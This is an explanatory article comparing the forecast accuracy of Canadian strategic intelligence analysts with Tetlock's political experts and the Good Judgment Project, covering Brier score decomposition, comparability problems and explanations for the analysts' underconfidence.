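# Forecast accuracy at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat compared with Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

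## How the three groups of forecasters were tested and scored

Geopolitical forecasting means estimating how likely events in world politics are, such as whether a president will lose an election, two countries will go to war, or oil will pass a certain price. Governments pay intelligence agencies to do it, and scholars and journalists often do it in public, but few of them check how often they were right. Three research programmes have measured the accuracy of such forecasts, and their results look hard to reconcile.

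The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* (EPJ, which here also refers to the study behind it) reported that the experts did little better than chance and were overconfident, meaning that they gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their record justified. From 2011 Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project (GJP), whose volunteers forecast well enough to win a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In Canada, the behavioural scientist David Mandel and the intelligence manager Alan Barnes scored forecasts by analysts in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat (IAS), the government's strategic intelligence analysis unit in the Privy Council Office, and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

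The three groups answered different questions under different conditions, and the researchers did not score them all on the same scale. The last-place result for Tetlock's experts therefore does not necessarily mean that they were the worst forecasters.

### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts from academia, government and think tanks for the study he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (EPJ, 2005). Most were economists, political scientists, journalists or similar professionals. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) also lists intelligence analysts among them, so they did not differ entirely in profession from the forecasters in the Canadian study. The typical participant had a doctorate, and participants averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political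 Judgment*.

A standard question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government could keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, or GDP could grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 6, 3 and 1 stood for probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that EPJ concentrated on events one, three or five years away, though some small side exercises looked 10, 25 or more years ahead.

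Accounts of the study differ on how many forecasts it produced. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000, and Gardner and Tetlock give 28,000. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio item from the time of the book's publication, gives more than 82,000 by the study's end in 2003. This last figure may count each of the three ratings separately, which would explain why it is roughly three times the others.

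Tetlock's experts had little at stake. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recall that the wary professionals had to be promised anonymity before they would cooperate, and that there was no formal competition with public winners and losers. They concede that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance". Collins suspects that the experts gave many of their answers without much thought, as people tend to do in long surveys.

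Tetlock set the experts against several comparison groups, and the verdict on them depends a good deal on which one a reader has in mind:

- The "dart-throwing chimp" is an imaginary forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes the same probability, 33%. The average expert beat it by a little.
- Undergraduates at Berkeley stood in for unsophisticated forecasters. The experts beat them easily.
- Experts also answered questions outside their own fields. Specialists struggled to do better than these visitors.
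- Simple extrapolation rules predicted that the recent past would continue. They did slightly better than the average expert.
- Formal statistical models (generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from past values of itself and of related variables) beat everybody.

The later paper on long-range forecasts states that EPJ did not show experts to be no better than chimps. Popular accounts often say the experts lost to the chimp, and Tetlock has objected to this more than once. The finding that should trouble experts is that someone who knew only a country's recent past, and assumed more of the same, would on average have matched or beaten them.

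Tetlock found that accuracy depended on the experts' style of thinking, while their political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no difference. He called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs work within one tradition, apply its central idea to every problem, and readily call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes take ideas from several traditions and accept contradictions. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were more likely to use "moreover" than "however" when explaining their forecasts, while foxes kept changing direction. As a group, hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing would have been. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules too, though not by a wide margin.

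### The analysts at the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied forecasts in existing reports rather than asking anyone to make new ones. The 15 analysts of the IAS's Middle East and Africa Division had written the reports between March 2005 and December 2011 for the Privy Council Office and senior officials across the government. The analysts were subject specialists, normally with postgraduate degrees, and many had lived or travelled widely in the regions they covered.

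Ordinary intelligence reports are hard to score because they express uncertainty in words, and readers can take "likely" to mean almost anything above a half. The Canadian reports were easier to score because Barnes, who directed the division, had introduced a fixed vocabulary in which each term stood for a number. For example, "very unlikely" meant 1 chance in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10 (Mandel, *Policy Options*, 2014). The scale had nine points: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10. According to *Canadian Perspectives*, Mandel's 2009 talk on the early results, analysts were supposed to choose the number first and then look up the words for it. The numbers stayed in the internal versions of the reports, so officials who received the finished version saw only the words.

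An analyst drafted each judgment in these reports and marked it as an unconditional forecast, a conditional one ("if X happens, Y is likely") or an explanation of something past or present. The division's manager reviewed the draft, discussed it with the analyst where necessary, and made the final decision on its classification. Other experts and officials usually commented as well. Mandel and Barnes therefore regard the forecasts as products of the organisation, whereas Tetlock's experts each filled in the ratings alone.

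Mandel and Barnes counted a judgment once even if a report repeated it, and then narrowed the set down step by step.

| Step | Judgments remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Keep only unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Drop those without a number, where the analyst wrote "could" or "might" | 1,943 |
| Drop those whose outcome was ambiguous | 1,562 |
| Drop 30 forecasts by teams of analysts and 18 with incomplete data | 1,514 |

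Two subject specialists from outside the division determined which forecasts had come true. Each coded a separate batch, but both coded the same 50 forecasts as a check and agreed on 90% of them. Their independence matters because Barnes had a stake in his own division's record. He was more involved in the rest of the coding, where he sorted the analysts into junior and senior himself and reviewed the coders' ratings of how difficult and how important each forecast was.

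### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting competition called the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament from 2011 to 2015. The tournament began with five university-based teams. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, they could use any methods they liked, and the most accurate team would win. The Good Judgment Project's rivals included the University of Michigan and MIT, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

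The intelligence community chose the questions and worded them so that the date and news reports were usually enough to determine the answer. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists questions such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012, and whether the yield on Spanish ten-year bonds would reach 7% before September 2012. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the plain average of a crowd of forecasters by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that GJP passed the fourth-year target in its first year.

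GJP's forecasters were volunteers and were not representative of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. It required participants to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Almost two thirds of those who qualified had some postgraduate training, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. The first year began with 2,246 people and the second with 1,648. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. Forecasters competed for reputation on leader boards, which displayed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental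 condition.

Unlike EPJ or the Canadian study, GJP was also an experiment. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three training groups and one of four ways of working. One training group had no training. The others had about 45 minutes of either scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, or probability training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before and to watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts. In the second year, the researchers kept the arrangements that had worked best and also put the first year's 60 top performers, five from each of the twelve combinations of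 training and way of working, into five teams of twelve. These were the superforecasters, described as the top 2%. Training, working in teams and grouping the top performers together all improved accuracy.

GJP participants could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed, which took 102 days on average. Most rarely did so. Participants averaged 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year and 1.8 in the second, while superforecasters averaged 7.8. GJP averaged each person's score over days as well as questions, so people scored better if they were right early and reacted quickly to news. The Canadian data, by contrast, contain IAS analysts' forecasts as they stood in their reports.

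### The Brier score

The ACE tournament and the IAS study both used the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It rewards confidence when a forecast is right and penalizes it more heavily when the forecast is wrong. Each event is coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and these outcomes, and lower is better. If an analyst gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it does not happen, the score is 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

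Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Mandel and Barnes counted only the squared error on the event, as above, so their scores run from 0 to 1. GJP added the squared error on the event *not* happening, so its scores run from 0 to 2. For the same 90% forecast, GJP would record 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. On any question with two outcomes, the GJP score is double the Canadian one.

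A single score mixes up several things, and researchers therefore split it into parts:

Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

The variance of outcomes is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of events that happened. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster. Discrimination (also called resolution) measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Forecasts are grouped by the probability given, and discrimination is the average squared distance between how often the events in each group happened and the base rate. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and calibration error is the average squared gap between the two. Tetlock also graded his experts on calibration and discrimination.

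A hypothetical forecaster gives 90% to 50 events, of which 48 happen, and 10% to another 50, of which 2 happen. The base rate is one half, so the variance of outcomes is 0.25. The frequencies in the two groups are 0.96 and 0.04, each 0.46 away from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.46², or 0.2116. Each stated probability is 0.06 away from the frequency in its group, so the calibration error is 0.06², or 0.0036. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.2116 + 0.0036 = 0.042. This forecaster discriminates very well but is a little underconfident, since the probabilities could have been closer to 0 and 1.

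For the 1,514 Canadian forecasts the sum is:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

An analyst who gave the base rate as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The actual score was less than a third of that, and would be 0.148 on GJP's scale. Dividing discrimination (0.182) by the variance of outcomes (0.240) gives 0.76, which is the basis for the study's best-known claim, that the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. The ratio measures only how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. It would be the same if every 90% in the reports had been an 80%, because the same events would still be grouped together. The division's ratio is not fixed. The first batch of data covered 580 forecasts from reports up to October 2006, and Mandel reported in a 2009 talk that a slightly adjusted version of the ratio was 58% for that batch.

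The calibration error was 0.016. Taking the square root, stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 12.7 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious.

Mandel and Barnes also report a cruder measure: 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. In the paper, they count a forecast of exactly 50% as a prediction that the event will not happen. Mandel's article in *Policy Options* excludes such forecasts, but there were few of them. The area under the ROC curve, a related measure, was 0.940. This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half, so guessing would yield 0.5. The similarity to 94% is a coincidence. Neither figure measures whether the analysts were as sure as they should have been, because the 94% counts correct forecasts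 of 60% and 100% equally, and the ROC curve depends only on the order in which forecasts rank events.

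## Whether the accuracy scores can be compared

Mandel and Barnes compared their results with those in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. The Canadian forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, while Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was also 25% smaller in the Canadian data.

The difference in calibration is modest. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) list a calibration error of 0.025 for EPJ. Taking the square root, Tetlock's experts were typically off by 15.8 percentage points, against 12.7 for the Canadians. (On these figures EPJ's gap is 25% larger than the Canadian one, which makes the Canadian one 20% smaller.)

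Explained variance depends partly on how people phrase their forecasts, so the much bigger gap between 76% and 20% may not be entirely a difference in skill. Suppose an analyst makes 200 forecasts that things will stay as they are, gives each a 90% chance, and is right 190 times. All the forecasts fall into one group, so discrimination is zero and the forecasts explain none of the variance. Now suppose the analyst rewords half of them, writing "a 10% chance of war" instead of "a 90% chance of peace", with five of the ten misses in each half. The base rate becomes one half, discrimination becomes 0.45², or 0.2025, and the forecasts explain 81% of the variance. The analyst knows no more than before, and the Brier score is 0.05 both times.

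Canadian analysts phrased some forecasts positively and others negatively, for example that a president would or would not win election. EPJ's experts instead gave a probability for every outcome on a list Tetlock had fixed. Some of the gap between the two percentages may therefore come from phrasing, though it is hard to know how much. The Brier score avoids this problem and also allows a comparison with GJP.

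### The Canadian and GJP scores on one scale

The Canadian score is 0.148 on GJP's scale. For questions that stayed open at least a month, Mellers and colleagues break down GJP's second-year scores by when people made their forecasts.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
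| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Someone who always says 50% (yes-or-no questions) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Canadian figure lies between the superforecasters' scores for the middle and last weeks. The conversion is approximate because some GJP questions had more than two outcomes.

GJP's daily averaging also complicates the comparison. A GJP forecaster's early uncertainty still counts in the final score after they update, whereas an analyst's forecast is scored only as it stood when it was written. Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for 100 days and ends with the event happening. A forecaster gives it 60% for the first 50 days, 90% for the next 30 and 99% for the last 20. Those forecasts score 0.32, 0.02 and 0.0002 on GJP's scale, and the average over the 100 days is 0.166. An analyst who wrote 60% in a report on the first day would score 0.32, and one who wrote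 90% on day 60 would score 0.02.

GJP's questions stayed open for about three months on average, and most Canadian forecasts looked less than six months ahead, so the superforecasters' first-week score is probably the closest match to a forecast in a report. The Canadians did much better, scoring 0.148 against 0.25. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a commentary published alongside the Canadian study, says more cautiously that GJP's best teams had scores similar to the Canadians' over similar time frames. Either way, the ordinary staff of one government division would be at least level with the top 2% of a large pool of keen volunteers, which would be remarkable if the questions were equally hard.

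### Time horizon and question difficulty

In their commentary, Tetlock and Mellers welcome the Canadian study but doubt that the accuracy scores are comparable. They worry about "apple-orange comparisons", starting with how far ahead people were forecasting. EPJ's experts did worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more, and the worst performers had strong theoretical commitments and did not feel accountable for their answers. In the Canadian study, 59% of the forecasts were for less than six months ahead and 96% were for less than a year.

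Accuracy seems to depend on how far ahead people forecast. In their later work on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range. Mandel and Barnes found that discrimination did not differ significantly between forecasts of under six months and those of over six months, but they had very few forecasts in the range where Tetlock's experts did badly.

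It is harder to compare how difficult the questions were than how far ahead they looked. Tetlock and Mellers point out that it is easier to get a good Brier score forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, than in St Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts gave 0% or 10% to events that did not happen and 90% or 100% to events that did. The coders classed 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but they did so after the fact, and Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were harder than. A question can look easy in hindsight because nothing happened. Their example is whether China and Japan will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by some date, where the answer may depend on one junior officer.

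GJP asked a very similar question in September 2011, about whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. If the officer had survived, the low forecasts would have scored well and the question would have looked easy.

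The two sets of questions also came about in different ways. IAS analysts wrote their own statements as part of a report. One of them, which Mandel and Barnes edited to remove sensitive details, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. IARPA wanted difficult questions with middling probabilities. According to Moore and colleagues, it rejected events with a chance below 10% or above 90% as too easy, which would have excluded many of the Canadian forecasts.

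Suppose a forecaster knows the exact chance of every event and reports it. If an event has a 5% chance, she scores 0.0025 in the 95% of cases where it does not happen and 0.9025 in the 5% where it does, so her expected Brier score is 0.0475. It is the same for events with a 95% chance. For events with a 30% or 70% chance, her expected score is 0.21, which is more than four times as bad, even though nobody could expect to do better on either set. Her expected overall score would match the Canadian 0.074 if about five in every six questions had a 5% or 95% chance and the rest had a 30% or 70% chance.

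The chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows, but this example treats it as a fixed property of the event. An election that looks like 60–40 to a well-read outsider may look like 95–5 to someone who has followed the country for a decade. So a large share of confident, correct forecasts might mean that the topics were easy or that the analysts knew their region well, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

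Tetlock and Mellers agree that EPJ did not show analysts to be incurably miscalibrated, but add that neither the Canadian study nor their own GJP has shown that analysts are typically well calibrated. They also note that the Brier score penalizes misses and false alarms equally, so an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III would have an excellent score.

### Tests of the easy-topics explanation

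In a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy topics explained their earlier results. They took 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and could code 2,013 of them. The forecasts expressed probability in words, which the researchers translated into numbers. Again, calibration and discrimination were very good and the forecasts were underconfident.

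The abstract does not name the office that wrote the reports. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews the research programme and describes its forecasts as "produced by and for the Government of Canada". The 1,514 forecasts in the first study all came from IAS memoranda, but a technical report from the programme, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014), used both intelligence memoranda and reports by interdepartmental committees. The 2017 results are therefore good evidence about Canadian strategic intelligence, but less clearly a second result for the IAS alone.

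In one test, key judgments, the main conclusions highlighted at the start of a report, were as accurate as the full set of forecasts. This makes it unlikely that analysts got good scores by padding their reports with trivial predictions. The key judgments may still have been easy, since "there will be no war this year" can be a report's most important forecast and also fairly safe.

The other test treated certainty as a sign that a topic was easy. Forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more discriminated less well than the rest, and calibration did not differ. If easy topics explained the good scores, the more certain forecasts should have discriminated better, so this result counts against the simplest version of the objection. However, the less certain group includes forecasts of 10% and 90%, which Tetlock and Mellers also complained about. The analysts were also underconfident, so they may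 well have given 75% or 90% to things that were nearly certain, which would put easy topics in the supposedly hard group.

A better test would ask outsiders to judge the same statements before anyone knew the outcomes, or compare the analysts with a simple rule that always predicts no change. Mandel and Barnes compared the analysts' forecasts with several guesswork strategies, which are easier to beat. Testing EPJ's extrapolation rules on the same statements would also be useful.

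### Forecasts too vague to score

The first Canadian study left out of its accuracy scores 372 forecasts that said "could" or "might" and another 381 with ambiguous outcomes. If analysts were vaguer when they were less sure, these exclusions would make them look more accurate than they were. GJP's volunteers could skip questions, but they could not give vague answers such as "might".

Mandel and Barnes tested how much the exclusions mattered. When they included the ambiguous outcomes, coding partial non-occurrences as 0.25, unknown cases as 0.5 and partial occurrences as 0.75, the average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. This implies that the ambiguous cases scored about 0.15 on average, roughly twice as badly as the others. Separately, when they treated each "could" or "might" as a 50% forecast, the average was 0.097. Even if all 372 of these forecasts had scored 0.25, the score for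 a 50% forecast with a clear outcome, the average would have been only about 0.109, still less than half the score for always forecasting the base rate.

So vague wording probably makes the Canadian record look better than it is, but doesn't explain most of it. Mandel and Barnes welcomed the small number of forecasts between 40% and 60%, the range that is least informative to officials, as a sign that analysts were not just playing it safe. But the reports may have contained more such forecasts, worded with "could" or "might" and so not counted in that range.

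The problem was larger in the 2017 study, where 1,609 forecasts (44%) were uncodable. Mandel and Barnes gave each of these a probability of 50% and still found a large improvement over guesswork. Codable forecasts also become less accurate when officials see only words, and Mandel and Irwin found that the loss is substantial if readers rely on their own interpretations of terms like "likely". The Canadian scores are based on what the analysts meant and would have been worse if based on what their readers understood.

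### Comparisons on shared questions

Some of these problems go away when two groups answer the same questions. US researchers have made such comparisons using the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the US government's classified network from 2010 to 2020. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market, trading points instead of money.

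Stastny and Lehner compared this market with traditional intelligence reports. They drew 99 forecasts from 41 US reports published between 2012 and 2014 and posted them as questions on the market. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so five experienced analysts who did not use the market read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Most questions had only two or three readers. On average, the reports' implied probabilities were off by 0.416 and the market's probabilities by 0.302.

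The market had fresher news, because the questions were posted at least 13 days after the report came out. But if that explained its lead, one would expect the lead to grow with the delay, and it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for those over 50 days. The readers also estimated what each report implied in light of current events, and the average error was still 0.394.

Neither method did well on these questions. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event a probability of zero would have produced an average error of about 0.18. Average error favours extreme forecasts, but the Brier score for this strategy would also have been about 0.18, compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports. The way the researchers derived the questions may be part of the reason. In their fictional example, a report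 warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread violence, and the question is whether a clash between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, though the report contains no such forecast. Stastny and Lehner also thought the questions were unusually hard.

In a commentary, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers had given their own forecasts before estimating the reports' forecasts. The two sets had a correlation of 0.52, and the readers who were worse forecasters also made the reports look less accurate. He suspected that the study had mostly compared the market with five readers' opinions. He also found that the readers' own initial forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.194, were about as accurate as the market's, which counts against crediting the market's success to the wisdom of crowds.

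Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that forecasts of the same events will naturally correlate. For example, someone's own guesses about Toronto's temperature each month would correlate with figures copied from a weather website. They compared each reader's estimates of the reports with other readers' personal forecasts and concluded that bias explained only about 12% of the variance. They added that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them, not as the analysts meant them. Their reply answers the point about correlation well, but it does not explain why the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The 0.252 for US reports and the 0.074 for Canadian ones also measure different things, because the US score depends on readers' interpretations while the Canadian analysts supplied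 their own numbers.

A more famous claim, that GJP beat professional intelligence analysts, comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which Tetlock and Mellers cite in their commentary. Ignatius wrote, based on a project participant's account, that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to secret data. His evidence is not public. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, say they do not know what he saw.

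The best public evidence is a later study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. It found that GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the study is very unlikely to have been his main source. GJP's method pooled forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that no data directly compare superforecasters alone with the analysts.

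Much of the 34.7% may be due to how GJP combined its forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a post by the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, examines this. GJP's best method gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. When GJP's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups did about equally well. The plain average of GJP's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best method after seeing the results, although several others were within 2% of it.

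The market may not have tested the analysts in their own areas of expertise. A commenter on the post by technicalities and colleagues points out that people on the market chose their own questions, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The Canadian analysts, by contrast, wrote about the region they covered.

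## Why the Canadian analysts were underconfident and the others overconfident

To distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, researchers subtract the share of forecasts that proved right from the forecasters' average confidence. People who are 80% sure on average and right 70% of the time are overconfident by 10 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. Calibration error doesn't show this direction, because it squares the gaps between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

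On yes-or-no questions, which made up most of GJP's list, Mandel and Barnes's formula measures the same thing as the method Moore and colleagues used for GJP. Moore and colleagues took whichever outcome a forecaster thought most likely and compared the forecaster's confidence in it with how often it happened. Mandel and Barnes subtracted the observed frequency from the stated probability for forecasts above 50%, and did the reverse for those below 50%. Suppose analysts give a 10% chance to a group of events and 4% of them happen. Mandel and Barnes's formula gives 0.04 − 0.10, or −0.06. Those analysts also gave each event a 90% chance of *not* happening, and 96% did not happen, so Moore and colleagues' method gives 0.90 − 0.96, which is also −0.06.

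The IAS analysts scored −0.076, meaning they were underconfident by 7.6 points (99% confidence interval 7.0 to 8.2). Since 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%, they must have been roughly 86% sure on average. GJP's forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. Moore and colleagues also report figures for the EPJ experts, taken from Tetlock's book.

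| Forecasters | Confidence minus share right (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| EPJ experts, long-term forecasts in their own field | more than +20 |
| EPJ experts, average | +12 |
| GJP, working alone without training | +4.3 |
| EPJ experts, short-term forecasts outside their field | about +3 |
| GJP, in teams without training | +2.8 |
| GJP, working alone with probability training | +2.0 |
| GJP, in teams with probability training | +0.7 |
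| IAS analysts | −7.6 |

The EPJ figures are only roughly comparable with the others because EPJ's questions usually had three outcomes, but they suggest that much of the difference between EPJ and GJP came from differences in the forecasting task. When Tetlock's experts forecast the near future outside their own fields, they were about as overconfident as GJP's volunteers. But none of these groups was underconfident on average, so short time horizons alone do not explain the Canadian analysts' underconfidence.

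GJP's forecasters were only slightly overconfident on average, but some of their forecasts were very overconfident. They said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those were right, compared with 90% of the forecasts made with 95% confidence. The certain forecasts were least accurate early in a question's life, when a lot could still change. The Canadian analysts were underconfident at both ends of the scale. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their average forecast was within one percentage point of the base rate, so they didn't generally expect too many events or too few.

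### Accountability to managers and readers

Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they were accountable, meaning they expected to have to justify their judgments to others. EPJ's experts were anonymous, so a bold forecast that failed had no consequences for them. GJP's volunteers earned no more for being right, but they had scores and leaderboards to motivate them. IAS analysts were not scored at the time, but they had to defend each forecast to a manager, and then to officials who might be sceptical and would remember a bad mistake.

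On this account, an analyst who writes "almost certain" and is wrong must explain the error, but nobody complains about "likely" when the event happens. The pressure to be cautious should be strongest for difficult or important forecasts, and the analysts were most underconfident on those. Median underconfidence was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones. It was 7.1 points for forecasts of greater importance to policy and 4.4 for the rest. Difficulty and importance each had a separate effect, but together they explained only about an eighth of the variation. The analysts' experience and the time horizon made no significant difference.

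Tetlock and Mellers partly agree. They regard the circumstances in which EPJ's experts did worst, including the lack of accountability, as "favorable conditions for generating overconfidence". Their earlier chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), notes that researchers have found that accountability improves calibration under some conditions. But better calibration would at most eliminate overconfidence. For accountability to explain underconfidence, analysts must be penalized more for being too sure than for being too cautious.

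Tetlock and Mellers also point out that in real life, failing to predict a big event usually brings more blame than a false alarm. Fear of missing an event often has the same effect on a forecast as fear of sounding too sure. An analyst who thinks a coup has a 2% chance may write 10% for either reason. The two fears conflict only when a dramatic event looks likely, since fear of missing it would push the forecast up and fear of sounding too sure would push it down.

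### Easy questions

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, and less overconfident or even underconfident on easy ones. This hard–easy effect is partly arithmetic. The Canadian analysts were right 94% of the time, so they could have been overconfident by at most 6 points, by claiming certainty every time, but underconfident by as much as 44. For someone who is right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions, as GJP's forecasters were overall, the limits are 37 points of overconfidence and 13 of underconfidence. A few careless errors in stating confidence would therefore tend to make the Canadians look underconfident and GJP's volunteers overconfident, even if the two groups were equally cautious.

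Within the Canadian data, though, analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts than on the easier ones. They seem to have lowered their confidence on difficult topics by more than their accuracy fell. Mandel and Barnes take this as evidence against the explanation that analysts were underconfident because their questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers's doubts about the difficulty ratings apply here too, since forecasts that the coders called "harder" may have been easy by GJP's standards. That could explain why analysts were underconfident on both the easier and the harder forecasts, but not why they were more underconfident on the harder ones.

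The analysts may have been more underconfident on harder topics because a larger share of their forecasts there were 75% rather than 90%, which left more room for underconfidence. A forecast of 90% can be too low by at most 10 percentage points, but a forecast of 75% can be too low by as many as 25.

### The probability scale and the review process

The analysts' nine-point scale had nothing between 90% and 100%. An analyst who thought an event was 96% likely, and did not want to call it certain, had to write 90%. This probably explains some of the underconfidence at the two ends of the scale. It can't easily explain all of it, because Mandel and Barnes found that they could make the forecasts much better calibrated by moving them to other points on the same scale, such as from 75% to 90%. (They also moved 90% to 100%, which the analysts may have had good reason to avoid.)

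Writing down numbers doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Mandel and Irwin found significant underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts whether or not the analysts had assigned numerical probabilities. For the forecasts made only in words, including the 2,013 in the second study by Mandel and Barnes, the size of the error depends on how the researchers translated the words into numbers. If they translated "almost certain" as 90% when the analyst meant 97%, some of the underconfidence would come from the translation.

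The review process is harder to rule out. Several people worked on each IAS forecast, and combining people's views can produce underconfidence even if no individual is cautious. Suppose two analysts initially think an event is as likely as not, and each then finds separate evidence that justifies a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so together the analysts should say 94%, but they will say 80% if they just average their forecasts.

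Reviewers who settled disagreements by choosing a middle estimate could also have produced the patterns that Mandel and Barnes attribute to accountability. People probably disagree more about hard topics, and important forecasts probably attract more reviewers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether analysts' first drafts gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the reviewed versions did.

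### Experiments on accountability

No study has run the best test, which would randomly assign IAS analysts to different incentives. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports a partial test. Kelly and Mandel gave anonymous tests to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts from across the government, before and after a commercial training course. Because the usual pressures were largely absent, they predicted that the analysts would be overconfident before training.

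The analysts were underconfident on one task and overconfident on the other. In the first, they judged whether statements were true, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo, and said how sure they were. Before the course, they got 80% right and were underconfident. In the second, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and the ranges were far too narrow. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, their confidence was 12 percentage points too low on the true-or-false statements and 34 points too high on the ranges.

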